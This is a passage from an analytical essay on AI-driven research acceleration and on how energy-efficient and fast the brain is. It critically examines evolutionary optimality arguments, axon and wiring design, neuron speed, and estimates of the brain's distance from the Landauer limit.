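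The share that METR credits to AI is also in dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with faster researchers has a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, separate from the power it uses to train its main models. Counting that growth, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. Under Greenblatt's exponents, if labour and experimental computing grew by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of their combined gain. Applying that 55% to METR's 80% gives AI a share of 44%.

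Even that smaller share reflects more than thinking speed. AI systems can also save a researcher time by working in many copies, working overnight, knowing more or making fewer mistakes, and none of these estimates separates the causes. The timing suggests that speed was not the main one. Language models already wrote many times faster than people talk in 2024, before the acceleration began. Kwa reports that code output per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times its old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026, when staff were probably starting to use Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Speed still contributes, because an equally capable model that wrote at a typist's pace would save far less time.

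Trammell suggests an experiment that could measure part of this. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and see how far each group got in a fixed period. At some size, extra agents would mostly repeat one another's work. Running the same number of agents at several speeds would similarly measure the value of faster thinking.

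## What natural selection optimises, and why neurons are slow

Faster thinking helps only when there is enough energy to run it, and the brain is the main evidence that it may need a lot. Animals have had neurons for more than half a billion years, yet even the fastest neurons fire only about a thousand times a second. Cannell thinks slow neurons are a sensible use of a small energy supply. Evolution may also never have had the materials for anything faster, in which case the slowness of neurons is weak evidence about what an engineer could build.

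### Best by which measure

A design is near-optimal if it comes close to the best achievable result on a stated measure, under stated constraints.

*Brain Efficiency* measures energy efficiency in operations per joule, space efficiency in operations per cubic millimetre, and speed by how long a learned task takes. It judges circuits by how many parts and steps they need for a basic job, and learning by how much experience it takes to build a circuit that good. Cannell mentions a sixth measure, how well the learned skills suit important tasks, but leaves it out, so a brain could do well on the other five and still spend much of its time on poor methods.

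How well designed a neuron is depends on the measure. The squid's giant axon sets off the animal's escape. Its width makes it fast, and escaping a predator is worth the energy it uses. Judged by energy per spike alone, it is a terrible design. Sengupta, Stemmler and Friston point out in *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System* that one spike in it uses orders of magnitude more energy than a spike in a pyramidal neuron, the main type of cell in the mammalian cortex.

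The constraints on natural selection matter just as much. The brain may be close to the best thinking organ that an animal could grow from protein and fat, carry in its head and run on 20 watts, but a computer company faces none of those limits.

### The argument from natural selection

Many people believe the brain is efficient without having measured anything, because of a general argument about evolution:

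1. Brains are expensive to run.
2. Selection against unnecessary expense has been strong and has lasted a very long time.
3. When a less wasteful design is possible, the animals that have it leave more offspring, so the waste disappears.

Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* that an organism that persistently uses more energy than it takes in will suffer, and its line will eventually die out. They conclude that engineers who want to save power should study brains.

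The brain uses a lot of energy that the body could use elsewhere. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) reports that the brain accounts for 60% of a newborn's metabolism, which puts the baby in competition with its mother for food. In adults, the brain, heart, gut, kidneys and liver together use 70% of the energy the body needs at rest, so a larger brain leaves less for the other organs. Selection also seems to respond to the brain's energy use. Bats that hunt in open spaces, where they need a lot of food but hunting takes little thought, have relatively small brains.

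The second premise holds better for some features of the brain than for others. Squid, flies, mice and people all use spikes and ion channels, the protein pores that let charged atoms through the membrane, so selection has acted on these features in an enormous number of animals. The large size of the human brain is much more recent. Cannell puts it at three times what one would expect for a primate of our build, and Bostrom and colleagues suggest that such rapid growth needed only fairly simple genetic changes. That seems more like enlarging an old design than perfecting a new one. Selection for heavier brains during the ice ages was also weak, with a selection differential (a measure of how far parents differ from the population as a whole) of only 0.0004 per generation.

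Weak selection acts slowly. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a recessive mutation that raises an animal's reproductive success by 0.1%. If the mutation starts in one in ten thousand copies of the gene, it takes 9,200 generations to spread to half of them. At 25 years a generation, that is 230,000 years, or most of the time our species has existed. A mutation with ten times the benefit would need about 23,000 years. So selection could have removed a large, easily corrected inefficiency from the human brain, but many small improvements may still be spreading or may never have appeared.

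The third premise fails when a better design can be reached only through worse ones. The human appendix may be an example. People might be better off without it, because it can become fatally infected, but smaller appendices become inflamed more often. If each small step towards losing the organ is harmful, selection keeps it, even though an engineer could remove it in a single step.

The narrower conclusion that remains is that the brain probably has few large faults that a small genetic change would fix, though it may have others that only a redesign could fix.

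### Three reasons an evolved design can be improved

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) ask a related question about drugs and genetic treatments meant to improve healthy people. If a change would be an improvement, why have people not already evolved that way? They accept three kinds of answer, and each also applies to building a machine.

First, the trade-offs have changed. For most of human history, food was scarce, so a brain that used more energy raised the risk of starvation. The birth canal, which cannot widen much in an animal that walks upright, limited the size of a baby's head. Babies could have been born with smaller heads and grown more after birth, but a longer childhood was risky too. Plentiful food and caesarean sections have relaxed these limits, and computers never had them.

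It is hard to tell how much more intelligent we would be without these limits. Bostrom and Sandberg give a correlation of 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability, and the 2021 chapter gives about 0.4. At those values, brain size accounts for 11% to 16% of the variation in cognitive ability between people. The correlations come from brains of fairly similar size, so they are weak evidence about a brain ten times larger.

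A second answer is that our goals differ from those that selection served. A technician who could never design a car might still turn a BMW into a crude rain collector, a use nobody designed it for. Selection favoured people who had surviving children, and did not specifically favour mathematics or the ability to look at a spreadsheet for hours. Watching for predators probably required a more distractible mind. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a brain with less cortex for smell, navigation or detecting movement might have more available for abstract symbols. The brain's efficiency is therefore weaker evidence that it is efficient at mathematics, because it could perform close to the greatest possible number of operations per joule and still use few of them to work on a proof.

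The last answer is that there are some designs evolution cannot produce. Bacteria can make microscopic metal crystals, but no organism can join them into a continuous piece of metal. Evolution probably could not have produced silicon chips either, however useful they would have been. Bostrom and colleagues add that showing evolution could not use a particular method isn't enough, because it may have been able to get the same result in another way. This condition applies to arguments for faster hardware.

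Evolution did find another way to speed up signals. Many axons are wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulation that makes spikes travel faster. But even the fastest axons carry signals about a million times more slowly than a wire does, so evolution does seem unable to match the speed of wires. It is less obvious that evolution faces a similar limit on energy efficiency, because nothing in the argument shows that metal and silicon can do the same work with less energy than protein.

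### What a wider axon costs

Wider axons carry signals faster but take up more space. Speed rises with the square root of the diameter in an axon without myelin, and in direct proportion to the diameter in one with myelin, according to *Branching Law for Axons* by Chklovskii and Stepanyants. Volume rises with the square of the diameter. Doubling the speed of an axon without myelin takes four times the diameter and 16 times the volume, while doubling it with myelin takes twice the diameter and four times the volume. However, *Myelinated axon physiology and regulation of neural circuit function* notes that axons in the brain and spinal cord thinner than half a micrometre (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre) generally have no myelin.

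Thicker axons carry signals faster, but they take up more of the limited space in the skull. They also push neurons further apart, so signals have further to travel, which cancels part of the gain in speed.

Suppose the cost of delay per unit length is a/dᵛ and the cost of volume is b·d², where d is the diameter, and v is 0.5 for bare axons and 1 for myelinated ones. The total is smallest when

dᵛ⁺² = av/(2b)

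Nobody knows a or b, so this cannot predict the width of any single axon. But when an axon splits in two, a delay before the split holds up the signals to both branches. The parent's a is then the sum of the branches' values, and the unknown prices cancel:

d₀ᵛ⁺² = d₁ᵛ⁺² + d₂ᵛ⁺²

By this rule, an axon that splits into two equal branches should be 1.32 times as wide as each branch if it has no myelin, and 1.26 times as wide if it does. Chklovskii (2003) found satisfactory agreement with published anatomical measurements. That suggests axon widths balance delay against volume consistently. It doesn't show that delay is given the right weight relative to volume, because the predicted ratios are the same for any weight.

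Width also limits how much information an axon can carry. *Resilience of compound action potential peaks to high‐frequency firing* found that small axons in the mouse optic nerve weaken during rapid firing as sodium builds up inside them, while large ones weaken less. Perge, Niven and colleagues (2012), in *Why Do Axons Differ in Caliber?*, calculated that doubling an axon's information rate would more than quadruple its volume and energy use. Two thin axons can therefore carry the same information as one thick axon using less than half the volume and energy.

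This is one reason brains have many slow axons instead of a few fast ones. Perge and colleagues think that axons work at the lowest acceptable rate, and that thick ones may exist for signals that receiving cells could not easily piece together from several slow axons.

### How thin an axon can get

Despite the advantages of thin axons, random noise seems to prevent them from being even thinner. A voltage change makes ion channels more likely to open but does not control them exactly, and occasionally one opens by itself. This hardly matters in a wide axon. Castelvecchi explains in *Faster, Smaller, Better* that in a very thin one, a single channel can let in enough charge to start a spike that the neuron never sent.

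Faisal and Laughlin (2007), in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, simulated individual ion channels in models based on rodent and squid axons. False spikes become exponentially more common as the axon narrows, and they overwhelm communication below a diameter of 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres. Real axons come close to this limit. The parallel fibres of the cerebellum average 0.2 micrometres, and the local axon branches of pyramidal neurons average 0.3.

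Noise already interferes with signalling at those widths. In a simulated axon 0.2 micrometres wide, using squid ion channels, false spikes appeared about once a second, which is within the range of the average firing rate in the human brain. Real spikes almost never failed, but their timing became less precise as they travelled. After two millimetres, a spike carried 2.6 bits of information, down from 3.5 at the start.

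These results come from models, because it is very hard to record from inside such thin fibres. The models still produced the same kinds of error even when the main properties of the membrane and channels were raised or lowered by half, unless the change made the axon useless.

The brain is closer to the limit in axon width than in axon volume, because shrinking a branch from 0.3 micrometres to 0.1 would cut its width to a third and its volume to a ninth. It would also slow the signal by a factor of 1.7 and leave the axon close to failing, so the usable saving must be smaller. The limit applies to membranes full of protein channels, which can open spontaneously. A metal wire has no such channels, although it has noise of its own.

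### Rearranging the brain to save wire

Another way to save volume is to put connected parts closer together. Early studies concluded that brains already do this about as well as possible, and that no rearrangement of the roundworm's clusters of neurons, or of certain areas in monkey and cat brains, would shorten the wiring. But these studies covered between 11 and 17 parts at a time, and usually recorded which parts were neighbours instead of how far apart they were.

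*Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths, due to Long-Distance Projections* (Kaiser and Hilgetag, 2006) used more detailed maps. A computer program kept every connection but rearranged the parts, and it found layouts with much less total wire. *Nonoptimal component placement of the human connectome supports variable brain dynamics* (Hayward, Huo and colleagues, 2023) did the same with brain scans of 280 young adults and found that the wiring in every brain could be shortened.

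| Nervous system | Parts moved | Wire saved, any swap allowed | Wire saved, only similar sizes swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 277 neurons | 48% | no figure |
| Macaque cortex | 95 areas | 32% | 12.5% |
| Human brain | 82 regions | 21.6% | 3.4% |

The last column covers only swaps between regions of similar size, because swapping a small region with a large one would push all their neighbours out of place. Under this restriction, the human brain looks very close to optimal. But the restriction permits only 4% of the possible swaps in the macaque, so it may miss savings from a more thorough redesign. On a scale where zero is the shortest layout the program found for the human brain and one is the longest, the real layout averages 0.45, barely better than the midpoint.

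Some of the extra wire is useful. When Kaiser and Hilgetag also let the program replace long connections with short ones between neighbours, it saved up to 90% of the wire, but messages then had to pass through more parts to cross the brain. Each extra stop adds several milliseconds when the parts are neurons, so shortcuts are especially valuable in a machine with slow parts. Hayward and colleagues suggest a different benefit. In their simulations, the shortened layouts produced about 20% less variation in how closely brain regions synchronised, and they think such variation helps the brain switch between tasks. Since they modelled each region as a single oscillator, this is only weak evidence about thinking.

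None of these savings is large in the context of the argument about machines. A brain that could work with 48% less wire is still within a factor of two of the best layout for its connections, while the disagreements over energy involve factors of up to a million.

Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026), in *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, tested whether the connections in the fruit fly's brain are themselves well chosen. They attached a model of the fly's eye to a complete map of its brain. Training could adjust the strength of existing connections but not add new ones. They gave the same training to randomly shuffled versions of the brain and tested all of them on telling circles from stars and on judging which of two colours had more dots.

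The fly's wiring did slightly but consistently better than shuffles that kept the real mix of short and long connections. Shuffles that ignored distance beat it, scoring 70% on shapes against the fly's 64%. Correig-Fraga and colleagues conclude that the fly's wiring is the most accurate for the amount of wire it uses. However, one type of shuffle that beat the fly used no more wire in total, because it had fewer connections, though they were longer on average. The fly's wiring is therefore the most accurate only if the mix of lengths is also fixed, which is a much narrower claim. The model also gives each signal just three steps to get from the eye to the cells that produce the answer, which favours long connections. Finally, beating random shuffles shows that a design is better than chance, but does not show that it is the best.

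It is not even clear that neurons minimise length. A network that minimises length should always branch in two, with the branches lying in one plane and meeting at 120 degrees. Meng, Piazza and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Surface Optimisation Governs the Local Design of Physical Networks*, using detailed images of neurons, blood vessels, corals and plants. In human neurons, 79% of branch points split in two, but others split into three or more, and the angles varied widely. Minimising volume did not fit the data either.

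Minimising surface area fits much better. It predicts that thick branches will sometimes split three ways, and that thin side branches will often leave at right angles. The human neurons had 4,003 of these right-angled sprouts, and 98% of them ended in a synapse. The rule probably has more to do with the resources needed to grow tissue than with those needed to compute. Every spike has to charge the membrane, so a smaller surface does save a neuron energy, but tropical trees fit the same rule and have no spikes.

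### Cells that waste little

The best evidence for efficiency comes from single cells, because researchers can say exactly what their job is. Sengupta and colleagues describe Laughlin's work on cells in the blowfly's eye that respond to contrast. Each cell has a limited range of voltages for signalling contrast. It conveys the most information if it uses every part of that range equally often, so common contrasts should take up most of the range and rare ones very little. Laughlin measured the contrasts in woodland and lakeside vegetation and found that the cells were most sensitive to the most common ones, as this reasoning predicts. A different response curve might work better in surroundings with a different mix of contrasts.

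Sensory systems also discard information they don't need. According to Sengupta and colleagues, unprocessed visual input would reach the brain at about 36 gigabits a second, and the retina reduces this to 20 megabits of useful data.

Spikes in the mammalian cortex are also energy-efficient. Sodium flows into the cell to raise the voltage, and potassium flows out to lower it. When the two flows overlap, they cancel each other, and the cell has to use energy pumping the ions back for no benefit. In the pyramidal neurons of mice the two currents hardly overlap, which makes the spikes about 80% efficient. *Metabolic cost as a unifying principle* (2010) proposes that saving energy, within the limits of what each cell has to do, helps explain why each neuron uses just one of billions of possible combinations of ion channels.

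Neurons built to fire rapidly use more energy per spike, because some of their sodium channels stay open while the voltage is falling, which makes the sodium and potassium currents overlap. Even the 80% figure only compares a spike with the lowest-energy spike possible in the same membrane. It doesn't measure how far neurons are from the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase information.

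### Why neurons are slow

The 2005 review *Neuroenergetics and the kinetic design of excitatory synapses* looks to the brain's energy supply to explain why brains work at about 1 kHz when a computer's clock runs at 3 GHz.

A neuron's membrane stores electric charge, and its voltage changes only as fast as current can flow through the open channels. To respond twice as fast, a neuron needs about twice as many open channels. Twice as many charged atoms then leak across the membrane each second, and the pumps that push them back use more energy, even when the neuron isn't signalling.

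As an animal's brain got faster, it would soon need more energy than the animal could get from food. A person's body uses about 100 watts at rest, 20 of them in the brain. If the brain ran ten times faster at the same energy per spike, it would need 200 watts, and the person would have to eat nearly three times as much. Thinking ten times faster probably wouldn't have helped a hunter-gatherer find that much more food, especially if they could run no faster.

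The need to save energy keeps most neurons far below their top speed, but it does not fully explain why that top speed is so low. Animals such as the squid, whose survival depended on speed, evolved wide, quick axons despite the energy these use, but the axons are still far slower than a wire. A neuron with unlimited energy would still be slow, because its channels are proteins that must change shape and because messenger molecules must drift across a gap at each chemical synapse. Both explanations seem to be true, but only the need to save energy gives an engineer a reason to choose slow parts.

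Slow parts save energy in silicon as well. A chip with a slower clock can also run at a lower voltage, and Sengupta and colleagues note that its power use then falls with the cube of the clock rate. At half the speed, the chip uses an eighth of the power but takes twice as long, so each job uses a quarter of the energy. Two such chips can finish a job in the original time on a quarter of the original power, provided the job divides neatly between them.

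### The price of a faster brain

Cannell estimates what it would cost to speed up a brain-like device. He starts from 10 watts, about half the usual figure for the whole brain, at 1 kHz, and assumes that power rises in proportion to speed. The last two columns below follow from his figures, with electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour.

| Step rate | Power | Human-speed thinking done per day | Electricity per day |
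|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kHz | 10 W | 1 day | 2.4 cents |
| 1 MHz | 10 kW | 2.7 years | $24 |
| 1 GHz | 10 MW | 2,700 years | $24,000 |

Ten megawatts would supply around 8,000 American homes, which is a lot of power for one mind. But the table also shows that a day's worth of thinking costs 2.4 cents at every speed. On this assumption, a fast brain is as efficient as a slow one and uses more power only because it does more thinking. Anyone who could afford to run a thousand of these devices at human speed could afford the electricity for one that ran a thousand times faster.

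No animal could supply its brain with 10 kilowatts, while a house with several electric heaters running uses about that much. So the scaling limits how fast an animal's brain can be, but it does not show that a fast brain-like machine is impossible.

It also depends on the energy per step staying the same at every speed. That could be too optimistic, since faster circuits usually need higher voltages. Cannell argues that transistors at the brain's very low voltage could still switch about a thousand times faster than neurons, which would cover the middle row of the table but not the last. The assumption could also be too pessimistic. If the brain uses much more energy per step than it has to, a better design would lower every figure in the table. No hardware matches the brain yet. Cannell estimated that holding a brain-sized network in memory would take about 1,000 GPUs of the 2021 generation.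 Those GPUs could run 1,000 copies at once, but each copy would use far more energy than a brain.

Heat is the more serious difficulty at the top speed. Cannell calculates that a 10-megawatt device the size of a brain would be hotter than the surface of the sun. He gives the brain a surface area of 0.01 square metres, but a smooth one-litre ball has nearly five times that. With the larger area, a device that loses heat only by radiation would reach about 7,800 kelvin, still well above the sun's 5,800.

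The machine could be larger than that and have coolant. A larger machine is easier to cool but has longer wires, and the distance a signal can cover per step falls from about 100 metres at 1 MHz to about 10 centimetres at 1 GHz. A mind a thousand times faster than a person, running at 1 MHz, could therefore fill a large room without signal delays slowing it down, so on Cannell's own figures neither power nor heat rules it out.

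Cannell's case for slow neurons is stronger when the power supply is fixed. Ten watts supports a certain number of synaptic operations a second, which a designer can spread over a large, slow memory or a small, fast one. If a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses ran a million times faster on the same power, it could keep only 10⁸ of them, about twice as many as in Correig-Fraga and colleagues' fruit fly map. He argues that the large, slow memory is far more useful, because anything that learns needs room to store its experiences.

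The trade-off is less strict for a machine that can leave most of its memory idle at any moment. Kimi K2.6, for example, uses only about a thirtieth of its weights for each token.

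## The least energy computation needs, and what the brain uses

How far a better design could lower Cannell's power figures depends partly on how close the brain is to the Landauer limit, which the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961. Published estimates put the brain anywhere from exactly at this limit to tens of billions of times above it, mainly because researchers count different things as bits.

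### Why erasing a bit releases heat

Imagine a box that contains a single gas particle and has a removable partition across the middle. A particle in the left half means 0, and a particle in the right half means 1. The surroundings keep the box at a constant temperature, T. To erase the bit, someone has to reset it to 0 by a procedure that works whichever half the particle is in:

1. Remove the partition, so that the particle can move through the whole box.
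2. Slowly push the right-hand wall in to the middle, which confines the particle to the left half.
3. Replace the partition and pull the wall back.

Only pushing the wall takes work. The particle keeps bouncing off it, and in a volume v it exerts an average pressure of kT/v, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). The work needed to shrink its space from V to V/2 is

W = ∫ (kT/v) dv, taken from V/2 to V, = kT ln 2

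The particle's average energy depends only on the temperature, so it is the same at the end as at the start. All the work has therefore gone into the surroundings as heat. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this heat is 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A better device would still need this energy, because the requirement follows from entropy, which measures how many states a system might be in. Erasure reduces two possible states to one, which lowers the entropy of the box by k ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much. The physicist Jess Riedel describes temperature as the exchange rate between energy and entropy (Open Philanthropy, *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020*, 2020), so at temperature T the erasure takes at least kT ln 2 of energy. *Bridging the Band Gap* (Tye, Hofmann and Stanley-Marbell, 2021) reports that experimenters confirmed the limit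 in 2012.

The formula assumes that 0 and 1 are equally likely. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), Wolpert, who studies the physics of computation at the Santa Fe Institute, says that the minimum energy is, more generally, kT times the drop in entropy. A bit that is 0 nine times out of ten has less entropy, so the minimum energy for erasing it is only 47% as high.

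### What the limit does not cover

Moving a bit without changing it erases nothing. If someone slid the box across a table with the particle still in its half, energy would be lost only to friction, which has no fixed minimum.

The limit also doesn't apply to a reversible step, meaning one whose input can be worked out from its output. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, is reversible. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, and the gate has lost the information about which pair it received.

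Riedel notes that a simple method converts ordinary computations into reversible ones, though they then run perhaps two or three times slower. The computer keeps its intermediate results, copies out the answer and then runs backwards, which clears its memory without erasing anything. Wolpert doubts that this saves energy, because anyone who wants to use the machine again must eventually erase everything it stored. Riedel replies that only the inputs and final outputs need erasing, and most interesting computations use far more memory in between. His argument seems stronger in principle, but he agrees that reversible steps would save little energy in present computers, which lose thousands of times kT per operation in other ways.

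Tye and colleagues describe a design that could use less energy than the usual limit. An ordinary circuit needs about a thousand gates to multiply two 32-bit numbers and add the result to a total, so it must use at least about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. A proposed optical machine multiplies through interference between beams of light, which is reversible, and could in theory use a sixtieth of that energy. However, the electronics that supply its numbers might use 300 times more than the ordinary circuit's minimum.

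### Where the brain's energy goes

The familiar figure of 20 watts is roughly the rate at which the brain consumes energy from sugar. In *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex*, Georgiev, Kolev and colleagues (2020) calculate that cells capture only 44% of this energy in ATP, the molecule that powers most of their work. On their figures, the whole brain has 9.6 watts of usable power, including 4.4 watts for the cortex.

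*The restless brain* estimates that 60% to 80% of the brain's energy goes to signalling, though it advises caution about the estimate. Performing a task often adds less than 5% to what the brain uses at rest. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* likewise puts the energy used for signalling at about four times that used for everything else.

Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, got a much lower figure for the human cortex. He attributed 13% of its energy to spikes and the synaptic currents they cause, 38% to maintaining the resting voltages of neurons and their supporting cells, and nearly half to work unrelated to signalling. He reached the 13% by subtraction, so small errors in the other figures change it a lot. For example, he assumed that the pumps in cell membranes use half of the cortex's energy. The number of spikes the cortex has energy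 for almost doubles if the pumps use 60%, and falls to an eighth if they use 40%.

Estimates of the energy used by a single spike also differ. Lennie's figure of 2.4 billion ATP molecules comes to about 154 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while Georgiev and colleagues estimate 23. Of those 23 picojoules, the voltage change itself uses 12.9, the incoming signals that trigger it use 7.6, and releasing messenger molecules at the synapses uses 2.8.

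Even 23 picojoules may be too high. Georgiev and colleagues assume that a spike lets in four times the minimum amount of sodium, a figure from an influential 2001 energy budget. *Synapses* explains that this budget relied on the squid's inefficient giant axons. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* reports that sodium entry is only 25% above the minimum, which would bring the total down to about 14 picojoules. The 2001 budget attributed 47% of the energy to spikes and 34% to the currents at receiving synapses. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* cites later figures for rodents of about 20% for spikes and 50% for synaptic currents.

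A single signal arriving at a synapse uses much less energy than a spike. It takes about 160,000 ATP molecules, or 10 femtojoules (0.01 picojoules), by Georgiev and colleagues' figures.

William Levy and Victoria Calvert divided the energy differently, into computation and communication. They use "computation" to mean roughly a neuron's combining of incoming signals until it fires, and "communication" to mean mainly sending spikes to other cells. *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, a preprint of their 2021 paper, puts computation in the human cortex at 0.1 watts and long-distance communication at 3.5 watts, 35 times as much.

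The ratio of energy spent on communication to energy spent on computation depends heavily on how energy use is counted. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) attributed 99.998% of the energy to communication, a ratio of 50,000 to one, and predicted that one aspect of neural computation runs close to the physical limit. Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, at first estimated a ratio of just over 20.

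If communication dominates, most of the cortex's energy is spent moving information, for which the erasure argument sets no minimum. Georgiev and colleagues, however, cite a separate theoretical result that sending a bit through a noisy channel also takes at least kT ln 2. Communication does not account for the whole gap, because Levy and Calvert found that computation alone uses about 10⁸ times more energy per bit than the ideal.

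### How many erasures the energy would pay for

*Upper Limit on the Thermodynamic Information Content of an Action Potential* treats a neuron as a memory that is erased when the neuron restores its resting voltage after a spike. One spike uses 23 picojoules, enough to erase 7.8 billion bits at the Landauer limit. At the same limit, the energy used by one signal arriving at a synapse could erase 3.5 million bits, and the brain's 20 watts could erase 6.7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

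Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, gives a higher total of 1.6 × 10²² because he takes the limit to be 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, the value the formula gives with a base-10 logarithm instead of a natural one. Using the correct limit more than halves his total but makes little difference to his conclusions.

These totals are upper limits, and the brain may perform far fewer operations. Sandberg describes a 1989 estimate by Ralph Merkle, based on the energy used to send signals along nerve fibers. Myelinated axons renew each spike at gaps in their insulation, and each jump between gaps uses about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. Ten watts would power 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps a second. Merkle took this to be about the number of synaptic operations and settled on a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ a second.

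Sandberg also considers how much energy a computer would need to imitate a synapse. A detailed simulation of a synapse's electrical behaviour takes 1.2 million arithmetic operations a second. With the corrected limit, a synapse's share of the brain's 20 watts is enough for 8.4 million bit erasures a second, or seven per operation. An ordinary digital computer would probably erase more than seven bits per operation, so it could not run the simulation on the brain's power even if it worked at the Landauer limit. Sandberg concludes that synapses are fairly efficient, but they look efficient only if a computer has to reproduce all their electrical detail. A simpler model of a firing neuron needs only 13 operations for each millisecond of activity instead of 1,200, which leaves enough energy for about 650 erasures per operation.

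A much lower estimate comes from measuring how quickly a network of neurons loses information about its earlier state. One simple simulated network lost about one bit per spike. If 100 billion neurons each fire once a second, the brain would lose 10¹¹ bits a second at that rate, which would take only 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts at the Landauer limit. Sandberg calls this a very weak bound.

Georgiev and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, that the cortex works at the limit. They suggest that the basic logical operation is the movement of a single proton within an ion channel. Moving one ion across the membrane uses about six times the Landauer limit, and a channel's voltage sensor usually has six charged sites, which they consider a good match. They do not show that the brain uses these proton movements as separate bits in a computation.

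| What counts as one bit | Energy per bit (joules) | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| One proton movement in an ion channel | 3 × 10⁻²¹ | 1 |
| One signal arriving at a synapse | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 3.5 million |
| One bit of visual information in a blowfly | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 17 million |
| One bit of computation in the human cortex | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 100 million |
| One spike | 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 8 billion |
| One spike, sharing out all 20 watts | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 67 billion |

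The blowfly figure in *Brain activity and cognition* is especially useful because it concerns information about what the animal sees, which researchers can define without a theory of how the brain computes.

### The claim of 79% efficiency

Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, calculate that the brain computes and communicates at 79% of the efficiency that the Landauer limit allows. Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Achieves 79% Energy Efficiency* told readers that the study had demonstrated this. Ma and Guo assume that the brain performs 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and erases 128 bits in each:

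6.24 × 10¹⁸ × 128 × 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ J = 2.37 W

They then divide 2.37 watts by 3 watts, their figure for the power the brain actually uses for computing and communication.

The number of operations comes from a model, not a measurement. In the model, groups of neurons arranged in spheres store information as repeating patterns of spikes. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, an earlier version of the paper, gives the working. The number of distinct patterns depends on how small a difference in timing can matter, and Ma and Guo use the Planck time, which is about 10⁴⁰ times shorter than a spike. This gives the brain 7.48 × 10¹⁸ bytes of storage, over a thousand times more than previous estimates. They assume that each operation handles 192 bits and that the brain works through its entire store every 50 milliseconds:

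(7.5 × 10¹⁸ × 8) / (192 × 0.05) ≈ 6.2 × 10¹⁸

Since 128 of every 192 bits count as erased, the brain would have to erase the equivalent of two-thirds of its stored information 20 times a second. That is hard to reconcile with memories that last for years.

Other estimates of the number of operations give very different efficiencies. The table varies the number of operations and keeps the 128 bits and 3 watts fixed. 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ are the ends of the range that *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* takes from earlier research, and the other figures come from Ma and Guo's model.

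| Operations a second | Basis | Least power | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.24 × 10¹⁸ | Model's higher storage estimate | 2.37 W | 79% |
| 1.72 × 10¹⁸ | Every neuron firing 2,000 times a second | 0.65 W | 22% |
| 10¹⁷ | Top of the earlier range | 0.038 W | 1.3% |
| 6.9 × 10¹⁵ | Model's lower storage estimate | 0.0026 W | 0.09% |
| 10¹⁵ | Bottom of the earlier range | 0.00038 W | 0.01% |

The 3-watt figure is also uncertain. Ma and Guo attribute it to Lennie, whose paper gives shares of the cortex's energy but no such figure for the brain. If signalling takes 60% to 80% of the brain's 20 watts, the efficiency falls to 15% to 20%, even with Ma and Guo's number of operations.

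Ma and Guo call their estimate of the limit "merely a rough reference", but they also treat its close match with 3 watts as evidence for their model. This evidence is weak, because their lower storage estimate is 900 times smaller and would not have produced the match. Sandberg had already warned in 2016 that assuming a number of operations and then calculating the energy "will give you any answer you want". He was replying to the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who had estimated that a computer equal to the human mind would need over 10 terawatts.

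### Why three physicists expected a large gap

In early 2020, while preparing his report on the brain, Carlsmith asked Riedel, Wolpert and a third physicist, Jared Kaplan, about using the Landauer limit to estimate an upper limit on the brain's computation. All three accepted about 10²² erasures a second as a rough ceiling and expected the true number to be far lower. Wolpert said that a rigorous calculation would need a large research project.

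In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020), Kaplan suggests that the ceiling is very loose, comparing it to using the world's population to cap the number of fraudulent votes in a US election. One reason is that a neuron's signal has to be large enough to stand out from noise, and the extra energy this takes ends up as heat. Another is that synapses rely on diffusion, which always increases entropy.

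Kaplan thinks most of the brain's computation is visible in the signals that pass between neurons. At 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic signals a second, a brain at the Landauer limit would have to erase between 7 million and 700 million bits for each signal. Almost all of that computation would be hidden inside the cells. Kaplan finds this implausible because neurons are similar across species, so animals with very few neurons would need the same hidden computation.

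Riedel adds that much of the brain's energy goes to maintaining its cells rather than computing. In his example, the instruction to kick a leg contains only a few bits, but the nerves use far more energy to send them than the limit requires. Engineers have come close to the limit only in special-purpose devices, and Riedel thinks it reasonable to guess that evolution has not solved such a hard problem either.

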